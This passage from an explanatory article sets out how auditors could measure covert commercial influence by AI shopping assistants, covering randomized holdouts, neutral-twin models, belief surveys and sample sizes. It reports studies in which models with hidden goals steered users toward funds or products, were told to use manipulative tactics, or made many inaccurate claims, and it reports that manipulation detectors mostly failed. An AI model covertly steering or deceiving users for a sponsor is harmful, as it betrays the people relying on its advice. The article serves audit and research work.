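The 16.9% gain is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Visitors who never chatted saw the same thing with either chatbot, so all of the gain must have come from the 8% who chatted. The share of these visitors who bought, booked or left their details was 21.6% higher with Javo. Unless they also spent much more per order with Javo, they would have to account for nearly four fifths of all revenue (16.9 ÷ 21.6 ≈ 0.78). Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and does not claim that anyone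 independently reviewed the statistics, so the exact figures deserve caution.

A company deciding whether to offer an assistant will care most about the comparison with no assistant. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* made a similar comparison among 44,000 consumers who had contacted an online retailer's customer service before buying. Two thirds of them got a chatbot, and the rest got the retailer's usual service. But this comparison is a poor measure of covert influence, because an honest assistant can also raise sales by helping people find what they want. A user would want to know whether the advice would have been different if nobody had paid for it, and removing the commercial instruction comes closer to testing that.

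### When the influence is in the model's weights

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. If a company has trained its model to produce sales, the commercial influence is in those weights, and deleting an instruction doesn't remove it. Both drafts then come from the same commercially influenced model, so they may agree perfectly and the program may flag nobody, even if the model steers every user. An experimenter could tell the model to ignore commercial interests. In the replication of the flight-booking experiment, a request of this kind nearly eliminated the effect of a hidden instruction, but it might not undo the effect of training.

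Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, show what such training could look like. Their system, developed at the Chinese retailer Alibaba and tested on simulated users, trains a model to work ads into its answers. Along with the user's question and profile, the model receives the candidate ads and the amount each advertiser has bid. Training rewards answers that are likely to bring clicks or purchases for high bidders, and penalizes answers that stray too far from those of the original model. In the ideal case, the chance of a given answer is proportional to

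(its chance under the original model) × e<sup>V/β</sup>,

where V is the sum of each advertiser's bid times the predicted rate of clicks or purchases, plus a term for breaking rules on how ads may appear. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

The formula suggests that setting all the bids to zero would produce a neutral draft from this system. The commercial part of V would disappear, and the ideal model would write as the original does, except for the effect of the rules on ads. A real model only approximates the formula, so it may still promote the products in its prompt, as it learned to in training. This method can't be used on a model trained on a general reward for clicks, because there are no bids to set to zero.

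An experimenter can still measure part of the influence by randomizing sponsorship. Whenever several sellers are willing to pay, the platform picks the sponsor by lottery, separately for each user, and records the result. In Alibaba's system, it could do this by shuffling the bids. The experimenter then compares how often people buy a mattress when it is sponsored with how often they buy it when a rival is. As with the randomly sponsored books, quality and price cannot explain the difference. Athey and colleagues point to a precedent in ordinary advertising, where the search engine Bing once randomized the positions of its top-ranked ads to measure the effect of position.

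Suppose that with a neutral model, 2% of users would buy brand A and 2% would buy brand B. Sales training then makes the model pushier, so that 3.5% buy whichever brand is the sponsor and 1.5% buy the other. By choosing the sponsor at random, researchers could measure that a brand's purchase rate is 2 percentage points higher when it is the sponsor than when its rival is. They could not detect the rise in total sales from 4% to 5%, because the total is 5% whichever brand is chosen. They would also miss a lasting preference for brand A that the model picked up in training, since that preference would be present whether A was the sponsor or not.

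Measuring the whole influence of training requires a twin, a second model that the company trains the same way on the same data but without the commercial reward. The experimenter can then draft one answer with each model and proceed as before. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the original model already serves as the reference during training, and it would make a fair twin if the company had changed nothing else since then. But companies improve their models in many ways at once, so an older model may give worse advice for reasons unrelated to advertising.

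Javo and GPT-5.2 differ in more than sales training, because Javo's maker built it on another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B without the sales training would have been a much better comparison, but Tannenbaum tested it only on simulated customers. On a sales test scored from 0 to 10, it got 5.73, the best general-purpose model got 6.21, and Javo got 7.01. Sales training therefore added 1.28 points, but comparing Javo with the best general-purpose model would suggest it added only 0.80.

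Training involves chance, so two models can recommend different brands even if neither had a commercial reward. An audit would ideally train at least two neutral twins to measure how much they differ, which could be very expensive for a large model. It also isn't obvious which data the neutral twin should be trained on. Users' clicks contain information about which answers they found useful, so a twin trained without them may be less helpful as well as less commercial.

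Researchers without access to a company's model could instead train an open-weight model with a commercial reward and compare it with the original. They would lack realistic data. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are no public records of clicks on ads inside generated answers. That team trained a program to predict clicks using simulated readers with different personalities, and suggests using its scores to train models that write ads. A model trained on these scores could show that such training can influence people, but not how much any company's own training does.

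### Cost, memory and leading questions

Drafting every answer twice doubles the cost of running the assistant, but an experiment rarely requires it. If only each user's first shopping question counts, the company can save the question and its history, reply with the assigned version, and draft the other answer later. Athey and colleagues suggest drafting the other answers in batches for a sample of questions, which is cheaper and doesn't keep the user waiting. In Tannenbaum's experiment, a whole conversation with GPT-5.2 cost about 14 cents, so one extra draft for each of two million users would cost well under $280,000, which is small compared with OpenAI's ad revenue. However, the later drafts must come from the same model version, and companies have retired some older models.

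Das and colleagues reduced the computation further by checking only a random sample of visits and using it to estimate how often the two versions differ for each product. In their simulations, sampling 0.1% of visits or fewer was enough to make the resulting bias negligible. In a real experiment, the method reduced the standard error by 36%, equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much data. But a popular product gets thousands of visits, while one person may ask an assistant for shopping advice only a few times a year, so a 0.1% sample would include no questions from most users.

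An experimenter could also skip the second draft and flag everyone who asks a shopping question. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar fallback, which compares everyone who completed a step required before they could see the ad. Suppose that 200,000 users in each group of the worked example ask about mattresses, and that 2% of those whose drafts agree buy. Comparing all 200,000 gives a t-statistic of about 3.3, which is higher than the 2.8 from comparing everyone but well below the 6.3 from comparing drafts.

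Many assistants draw on earlier conversations, so past commercial answers can bias even a neutral draft. If the commercial version praised one brand's foam throughout last year, a user's saved profile may list foam as her preference, and the neutral draft will be based on that preference as if she had formed it on her own. The experiment would then measure only the effect of further commercial answers, much as Google's retargeting experiment measured only the effect of two more weeks of ads. Starting with new accounts would solve this, but new users may not behave like established ones.

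The unshown draft must also have no side effects. A ghost ad is only a log entry, but an assistant may save a memory, search a store or put a product in a cart while writing. The system should therefore write both drafts in isolated copies of the conversation and carry out only the actions from the answer it shows. If it writes both drafts before replying, both groups should wait equally long, since a slow answer may itself discourage people.

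The program can miss leading questions. Suppose the commercial draft asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, while the neutral draft asks about sound quality. Neither draft recommends a brand, so the program doesn't flag the user. Because everyone gets the neutral text until their first flag, the commercial group never sees the leading question. One solution is to flag users whenever the drafts ask about different features. Another is to have a simulated user answer both questions, and flag the real user if the final recommendations differ. The comparison would be fair even if the simulation were inaccurate, because the program flags users in the same way in both groups. But a poor simulation would flag some users whom the question wouldn't affect and miss others whom it would, so the estimate would be noisier and capture less of the influence.

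No set of flags will catch all influence, since a draft can persuade through its tone while recommending the same brand as the other draft. To measure how much the flags miss, the experimenter can add two more groups, give each its own version from the first word, and make an intention-to-treat comparison. If that found 600 extra purchases per million users instead of the 300 in the worked example, about half of the influence would have come from answers the program didn't flag.

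## How can a change in belief be measured?

Researchers can test an assistant's effect on beliefs with the same random groups they would use for purchases, but the outcome is harder to collect because a new belief about foam mattresses, unlike a purchase, leaves no record outside the study.

Researchers can ask users what they believe before and after a conversation with the assistant, but asking beforehand can affect the later answer. A user who has just rated the statement "foam is best for back pain" will probably pay more attention when the assistant mentions foam. The user may also guess the purpose of the study, and then either give the answer the researchers seem to want or deliberately stick to their first answer.

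### Surveys and bets

Researchers can choose among several measures, and each one misses something.

| Measure | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same question before and after the chat | Shows how far each person's answer moved, so the study needs fewer people | How people would have reacted if the first question hadn't alerted them |
| A question only after the chat, with random assignment | Nothing alerts people beforehand | Which individuals changed their answers |
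| A brand-lift question, such as "Would you consider this brand?" | Cheap enough to put to a platform's ordinary users | Whether the belief is true, and what people who ignore the survey think |
| A choice with money at stake | A careless or polite answer costs the person something | Beliefs that don't affect that choice |

A before-and-after survey still needs a holdout, because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Someone who answered carelessly the first time may think harder the second time, and someone who started at 95 out of 100 has little room to move except down. To check whether the first question distorts the result, researchers can ask it of only a random half of each group. If the commercial version raises agreement by 8 points among people who answered the question beforehand and by 5 points among the rest, asking it first accounts for about 3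 of the 8 points, apart from sampling error.

All these measures can miss a change in which brands come to mind, because they usually name the brand. A shopper has to think of a brand before choosing it:

chance of buying = chance that the brand comes to mind × chance of choosing it once it has.

A survey should begin with an open question, such as "Which mattress brands would you look at?", and name brands only afterward. Suppose 40% of mattress shoppers think of a rival brand, and a quarter of those buy it. If a commercial assistant never mentions the rival, perhaps only 20% will think of it, and its sales will fall by half. Yet everyone asked to rate the rival may still rate it as highly as before, since the question has reminded them of it.

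People answer more honestly when money is at stake, as in the keep-or-cash test with books. In a more precise version, people state the highest price they would pay for a product. A computer then draws a price at random, and anyone who named at least that much buys the product at the drawn price. The best strategy is to answer truthfully, because a person who names too high a figure may overpay and one who names too low a figure may miss a good deal. This test measures how much a person values the product in dollars, but not which belief explains that value. A person might pay $100 more for a foam mattress because they believe a false claim about back pain or because they like how foam feels.

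### When some people don't answer

Even when users are randomly assigned to two groups, the people who answer a survey may differ between them. Suppose the commercial version has no effect on belief, and 30% of the 10,000 users in each group believe that foam is best. In the holdout, 20% of both believers and doubters respond, so 600 of 2,000 respondents hold the belief, the correct 30%. In the commercial group, enthusiastic talk about foam pleases people who already like it, and 25% of them respond. Doubters still respond at 20%, so believers make up 750 of 2,150 respondents, or 34.9%. The survey shows a lift of 4.9 points even though belief is the same in both groups.

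In general, if a share p of a group holds the belief, and believers and doubters respond at rates r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub>, then

measured share = p × r<sub>1</sub> ÷ (p × r<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × r<sub>0</sub>).

Equal response rates in the two groups don't rule out this bias. If the talk about foam also irritates doubters, so that only 1,250 of the 7,000 respond, both groups have 2,000 respondents, but the false lift grows to 7.5 points.

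One safeguard is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. With a 20% response rate and 30% of respondents believing the claim, the true share could be anywhere from 6% (if no one else believes it) to 86% (if everyone else does). That range is too wide to be useful, but it narrows as more people respond. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) lost only 1.7% to 3.5% of participants after assigning them to groups. The losses differed somewhat between groups, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their earlier opinion, and the main results held. Even if that assumption were wrong by an average of 20 points for the missing 3.5%, a group's average would change by only 0.7 points.

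A platform that surveys its ordinary users will rarely get so many answers. It can compare respondents in the two groups on facts it recorded before the experiment, such as age and past purchases, but this won't reveal differences in opinion that those facts don't predict. An outcome that is also recorded for people who skip the survey helps more.

### A precedent from the 2020 election

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested ads on working platforms. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users and replaced them with other ads. The main analysis covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including those who kept the political ads. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about ads.

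About three quarters of participants completed the final survey, and the share did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers also matched participants to public records of voting and campaign donations, which covered people who had skipped the survey. The records gave a more precise estimate of how removing ads affected donations, with a 95% interval of −$2.50 to $0.78 per person, compared with −$7.70 to $2.30 in the survey.

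Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, opinions of the candidates, turnout or donations. The estimates ruled out effects above 0.043 standard deviations for knowledge and polarization. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 1 point.

The design suits an audit of an assistant because it removed a whole category of influence instead of testing one ad. But its result is a poor guide to what such an audit would find. The ads went mostly to each party's own supporters, and among presidential ads, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The sample was also unusual, since only about one in 195 of the invited Facebook users completed the first survey. The ads were also so cheap that a tiny effect would have covered their cost, and Allcott and colleagues could not rule out an effect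 that small.

### How far can a conversation move people?

Conversations with a model can change political opinions much more than those ads did, at least when the model is trying to persuade and people have agreed to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, models that argued for a position moved people 9.4 points toward it, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), even expert human persuaders now do worse than AI in written conversation.

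These figures are a benchmark for deliberate persuasion. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and stayed on one issue, whereas a sponsored recommendation might take up two sentences of an answer. But people may hold weaker opinions about mattress foam than about immigration, and those opinions would be easier to change.

Google DeepMind tested whether changes in belief carry over to behavior. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, investing and health supplements. Some participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them toward a riskier fund. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these users and not to deceive the other half. The remaining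 participants read cards with arguments for one side.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if a person who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint, and as "strengthened" if a person already on the promoted side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They then tested whether people would act by letting them sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. Participants could also give up part of a bonus to donate to a cause, invest in their chosen strategy or get a trial of a supplement. The percentages here come from the study's counts.

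| Outcome | Read cards | Chatted, model had a hidden goal | Chatted, model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investing: put up money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: put up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: put up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effects on money were much smaller than those on beliefs, and statistically significant only for investing. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have exaggerated the effect on what people would do. But the money measure is also flawed, because it mixes persuasion with confidence. In the investing and health experiments, participants put money behind whichever option they had chosen, so the measure also counts money from someone who resisted the model and confidently invested in the other fund.

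Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who didn't. The odds of changing sides about investing were 327/175 among people whose model was instructed to manipulate and 153/282 among people who read cards, a ratio of 3.44. But 65% of the first group changed sides, compared with 35% of the second, so people in the first group were only 1.9 times as likely to do so.

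The comparison group also limits the conclusions. Its members read one-sided cards, so the experiment measures how much more a persuasive chat moved people than persuasive reading did. The low figures for health may partly reflect the cards used there, which looked like reviews from other users and were more effective than those in the other experiments. A commercial audit would need a neutral chat as the comparison instead. The researchers also found that Indian participants often differed from British and American ones, but that analysis pooled the chat and card groups, so it shows that people in these countries changed their views at different rates without showing that the model affected them differently.

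### Influence that nobody requested

A model can also change opinions without being told to persuade. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) describe two sources of influence in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Prompting bias comes from what someone asks the model to write, while latent bias is already in the model. A reader who only wanted to learn about a historical event can therefore come away with a different opinion of it.

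*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 news summaries from three browsers and found less political bias and negative emotion in them than in the original articles. This finding is about the text, so it doesn't show what readers believed afterward.

In a commercial audit, any latent bias that the commercial and neutral versions share cancels out of the comparison between them.

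### Can the wording reveal the effect?

Manipulative wording in a transcript predicts changes in belief poorly, although analyzing transcripts would be much cheaper than surveying people. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions flipped 49% and 46% of beliefs, a difference that chance could easily explain. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to change beliefs, perhaps because the tested model used these tactics when users resisted.

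The researchers analyzed wording only in the policy experiment, so that result doesn't show that manipulation is harmless. In the health experiment, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%, a statistically significant difference. The program that labeled the tactics was also unreliable in difficult cases, where it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time.

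Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested existing manipulation detectors more directly in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful or beneficial to the user. For example, a user might ask whether mental health apps help, while the model had a hidden incentive to promote premium products. Before and after the chat, the user rated the statement that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

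The researchers then compared the detectors' scores with how far each person's rating had moved in either direction. Only a general persuasiveness score correlated significantly with the change, and that correlation, 0.137, accounts for about 2% of the variation. Scores for truthfulness, fairness and specific manipulative tactics had correlations close to zero.

The ratings may partly explain the failure. The typical person's rating barely changed, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Some of that variation was probably careless answering, which no detector could predict. Each person's change also includes any change that an ordinary chat would have caused. A fairer test would check whether conversations with high scores come from versions of the assistant that shift people's ratings more on average.

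Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating, with correlations between predicted and actual changes of 0.38 to 0.46. But the models had access to the person's first rating, which makes the task easier. A program that ignored the conversation and predicted 60 for everyone would predict a fall for people who started at 95 and a rise for people who started at 10, and would often get the direction right. The models' predictions are also not accurate enough to replace a survey, with errors averaging at least 14 points. GPT-4o underestimated the average change, predicting 2.0 points when the real change was 3.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it, predicting 5.5 and 6.1. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models as underestimating how much people change.

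### Learning or manipulation?

A user may want their beliefs to change. Someone who asks about mattresses hopes to learn something, and a good answer should change their mind if they were wrong. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, such as by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh.

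A high density of factual claims doesn't show which of these has happened. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracies don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since instructing a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

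Three tests can help an auditor separate learning from manipulation. The simplest is to ask users factual questions with known answers, such as how two mattresses performed in independent durability tests. If users of the commercial version answer less accurately than the holdout group, they have been misled. The questions should also cover rival products, because an assistant can mislead users by choosing which true facts to mention.

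Researchers can also choose the sponsor at random, as in the book experiment, but ask users for their opinions instead of counting their choices. Suppose 60% of users think brand A is better when A is the sponsor, but only 40% do when B is. Their overall judgment then depends on which brand is paying, though they may still have learned true things about whichever brand the assistant praised.

The auditor can also reveal the sponsor, show users the neutral answer, and ask whether they stand by their opinion. This comes closest to measuring whether people accept the influence once they understand it. But some will change their answer out of annoyance, as some people in the book experiment probably did after the debriefing.

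### Comparing assistants with public deliberation

On political questions, where people disagree about the right answer, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging influence by comparing it with a process that most people would consider fair. Their benchmark, *DeliberationBench*, uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens gives its views in a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then takes the survey again. If talking to an assistant moves opinions in the same direction as the poll did, that is some evidence that the influence is benign.

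The team randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either policy or travel with one of six models, without telling the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. The average change in opinion on each proposal was positively associated with the change in those polls. There was no sign of this association among people who discussed travel, so the content of the policy discussions appears to have mattered.

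The match was only partial, since deliberative polls had brought participants' views closer together, while views spread out slightly after conversations with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. Even with an association across 65 proposals, a model could still push the wrong way on a few of them, and a company would need to slant its model's answers only on the proposals that affect its profits. The researchers call differences that benefit a model's maker especially concerning.

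The standard is hard to apply to claims about products. Nobody has held deliberative polls on mattresses, and the results would go out of date whenever a manufacturer changed a model or a price. Many product claims can also be checked in a laboratory, so there is less need to infer the truth from what informed citizens come to believe. Where there is no single right answer, the best choice depends on the buyer. Good advice should lead a heavy person with back pain and a light sleeper on a tight budget to want different mattresses, but a deliberative poll measures how a group's average opinion changes.

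The approach might work for broader beliefs that benefit a whole industry, such as the belief that expensive mattresses are generally worth the money. Researchers could give a panel of shoppers independent test results and time to discuss them, then compare the change in their views with the change after a chat with the commercial version.

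## How large must a study be, and which comparisons mislead?

Detecting the effect in the book experiment would take about as many people as fit in a classroom, but a study of ordinary purchases may need over 300,000 people in each group. The number depends on how large the effect is compared with the usual variation in what people do. A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If the groups differed from the start, the estimate will be more precise but still wrong.

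### The sample-size rule

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two groups of n people each and compare the average outcomes. Let δ be the true effect and σ² the variance, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then √(2σ²/n).

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would push the estimate below the line half the time, so the study's statistical power would be only 50%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its center, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

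δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ δ².

The multiplier is closer to 15.7, the value used here. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p × (1 − p), averaged over the two groups.

| Effect to detect | Average variance | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a sponsored book rise from 22.4% to 61.2% | 0.206 | 22 |
| Agreement in a survey rises from 50% to 52% | 0.250 | 9,800 |
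| Purchases rise from 2.0% to 2.1% | 0.020 | 315,000 |

The first row is for the 38.8-point gap between the search page and the persuading chatbot in the book experiment. The formula is only approximate for groups that small. Because it divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

The table gives the minimum sample sizes under good conditions. If 20% of people answer the survey, the researchers must invite 49,000 per group. The purchase study needs 630,000 people in total if the groups are the same size, but about 1.75 million if the holdout is 10% of users, as in the typical Facebook experiment.

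Conversations about products a person could buy are also rare. They make up 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations, according to research cited in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026). At that rate, it takes about 30 million conversations to find 630,000 about shopping. OpenAI, with more than 1.2 billion weekly users, has that many within a day, but a university team with a few thousand volunteers could not collect them.

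### Why sales are so noisy

Studies that measure spending in dollars face even more variation, because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyzed 25 experiments in which large US retailers and financial companies spent $2.8 million on Yahoo ads. In a typical retail campaign, the average customer spent $7 over about two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75.

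The ads cost $0.14 per person. If half of each sale is gross profit, a campaign that raises sales by $0.35 per person earns $0.175 per person, a 25% return. The rule requires 15.7 × (75 ÷ 0.35)², or about 720,000 people per group, to detect that gain. Using a slightly looser standard of significance, Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 2 million people would detect it about 95% of the time, while one with 200,000 would miss it nearly three-quarters of the time.

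Any significant estimate from the smaller experiment would be too high. The standard error is about $0.34, so only an estimate above $0.55 would count as significant, and that is more than 50% above the true value of $0.35. If a small study of an assistant reports a large effect, the estimate may be too high for the same reason.

Finding out whether the ads were worth their cost is much harder. The campaign breaks even with $0.28 of extra sales per person, so distinguishing a 25% return from a zero return requires detecting a difference of $0.07 per person. That difference is a fifth of the original effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or 18 million per group. Observing both groups for two weeks would take about 72 million person-weeks.

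Lewis and Rao conclude that a usefully precise experiment typically needs more than ten million person-weeks. Only three of the 25 experiments they analyzed could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, though the median campaign reached over a million people. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval 100 points wide, an advertiser might know only that the return was between −40% and 60%.

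An audit of covert influence is easier in one respect, because it only has to detect a change in people's behavior, not determine whether the change was profitable. Sponsored answers may also have larger effects than the banner ads in these experiments, which promoted big companies that customers already knew. Even so, experiments on Facebook suggest that very large samples can be too small. The median experiment in Gordon and colleagues' *Close Enough?* had over 7 million users, but the chance of detecting a 10% lift was below 50% for a quarter of the outcomes that advertisers measured.

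### Can a study do more with fewer people?

Past purchases help predict later ones, so adjusting for them reduces the unexplained variance in a study's sales data. Lewis and Rao found that this adjustment removed up to 40% of the variance. Removing half would be equivalent to doubling the sample, but would shrink the standard error by only 29%, so a study with a tenth of the sample it needs would still be too small.

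Observing people for longer helps only while the effect lasts. If purchases vary equally and independently from week to week, the t-statistic after T weeks is proportional to the total effect divided by √T. Suppose an ad raises sales by 5% in its first week and 2% in its second. The two-week total gives 7 ÷ √2 = 4.9. If the effect in the third week is 1%, including that week lowers the figure to 8 ÷ √3 = 4.6, because the noise grows proportionally more than the total effect. Lewis and Rao's rule of thumb is that another week is worth including if its effect is at least half the average so far, here 1.75%. When people's purchases are similar from one week to the next, extra weeks add even less, and recruiting new people helps more.

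Concentrating on the people most likely to respond can help much more. In the earlier mattress experiment, comparing only flagged users cuts the required sample from about a million users per group to 200,000.

### What "no significant effect" means

Suppose a company gives 20,000 users the commercial version of its assistant and another 20,000 the neutral version. In the commercial group, 2.1% buy the sponsored mattress, compared with 2.0% in the neutral group. The difference of 0.1 percentage points has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, and the company announces that the commercial version had no significant effect on purchases.

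The announcement is true, but it is very weak evidence that the commercial version has no effect on purchases. If that version raised purchases by 0.1 points, a study of this size would have about an 11% chance of detecting it. A company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by keeping its study small.

The confidence interval is more informative. It runs from −0.18 to 0.38 points, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with a 19% rise in the sponsor's sales. The company should have reported the largest effect that the study rules out:

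upper limit = estimate + 1.96 × standard error.

Here, the study rules out increases above about 0.38 points and says little about smaller ones.

Lewis and Rao describe an experiment in which eBay changed its search ads in randomly chosen regions. The ads raised sales by an estimated 0.44%, with an interval from −0.77% to 1.66%, so the effect was not significant. The best estimate was that eBay lost 68% of what it spent. But at the top of the interval the ads returned 16% more than they cost, so even this very expensive experiment didn't settle whether they were profitable.

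The book experiment's finding that labels made no significant difference has the same weakness. Detecting a fall of 5.7 points takes nearly 1,200 people per group, and the experiment had about 400.

Before starting, researchers should decide how small an effect would be harmless, then make the study large enough to rule out anything bigger. By the same sample-size rule, if 2% of people normally buy, a study needs about 308,000 people per group to have an 80% chance that the upper confidence limit falls below 0.1 percentage points when the true effect is zero. Whether an effect of 0.1 percentage points is harmless depends on how many people use the assistant. Among 50 million shoppers, it would mean 50,000 extra purchases.

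### When the groups differ from the start

In the typical Yahoo campaign, a profitable ad raised spending by 5%. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't would make it look twice as effective as it was if the first group would have spent 5% more anyway, and completely ineffective if they would have spent 5% less. A larger sample wouldn't correct either error.

Lewis and Rao give a more dramatic example, though its size depends partly on wording. An ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, so the ad breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. They say that if targeted people have a "10% higher baseline purchase probability," the existing difference between the groups is 600 times the ad's effect. That is correct only if "10%" means 10 percentage points (0.10 × 6,000 = 600), which would be very strong targeting. If 2% of people normally buy and targeted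 people are 10% more likely to, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, or 12 times the ad's effect, which is still far too large to ignore.

Advertisers have made such comparisons anyway. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that sells audience data, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that measuring an online ad's effect on sales was a "straightforward" matter of comparing the purchases of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. He reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao point out that if ads worked that well, they should have cost at least ten times as much.

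Gordon and colleagues used Facebook's data to test whether a company could correct for the differences if it knew enough about its users. They set aside the holdouts from their 663 experiments and tried to estimate each ad's effect from the treated group alone, by comparing eligible users who saw the ad with those who didn't. They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user and experiment, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond.

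One method, matching, estimated each user's chance of seeing the ad and compared users with similar chances. The other, double machine learning, also predicted each user's purchases, then corrected for errors in both predictions. The experimental results were the benchmark for both methods.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
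| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The errors for individual ads were larger than these medians suggest, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the medians. Double machine learning's estimates differed from the experimental lift by a median of 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final ones. The method usually improved on simply comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't, but it removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome.

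Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether a user sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, such as which other ads were competing, and Facebook doesn't keep those details. The estimates were worst for ads aimed at people who had already dealt with the seller, probably because those people differed most from everyone else. An assistant that recommends products based on a user's questions would raise the same difficulty, because most people who get a mattress recommendation already want a mattress.

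### Learning from past experiments

The same researchers have since had more success with a different approach. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) predict a campaign's effect from the results of other campaigns instead of correcting for differences between users. They trained a model on campaigns that Meta had tested with holdouts. The model's inputs were facts available without a holdout, such as each campaign's budget, its audience, the share of users who saw the ad, and the number of purchases within a week of a click. It learned to predict how many extra purchases or other actions the ads caused per dollar.

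The predictions had an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Counting actions within a week of a click, a common industry measure, scored 0.19.

The model's advantage over the click count is smaller when they are used to make decisions. The researchers imagined a manager who continues a campaign only if it causes enough extra purchases per dollar. Decisions based on the model's predictions would differ from those based on the experiment in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for decisions based on the click count. The click count did fairly well because it ranked campaigns in roughly the right order, even though it overstated the average effect by a third.

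The "2,226 Meta ad experiments" in the abstract are also really 998 experiments, most of which measured several outcomes that were counted separately, so there is less evidence than the abstract suggests. The test is easier if the model trains on a campaign's page views and then predicts the same campaign's purchases. R² fell to 0.72 when the model was tested only on advertisers missing from the training data, to 0.60 when it predicted 2020 campaigns from 2019 ones, and to 0.56 when it trained on other industries and predicted results for travel companies.

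To use this method on assistants, someone would first need to run hundreds of experiments on them. The Meta model's R² was 0.37 when it was trained on only 50 results. Gordon and colleagues also warn that clicks may be much less informative on search engines, where people arrive already intending to buy. A person who asks ChatGPT to recommend a mattress is more like someone using a search engine than someone scrolling through Facebook, so the Meta results may not apply to assistants.

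### Counting sales after an ad

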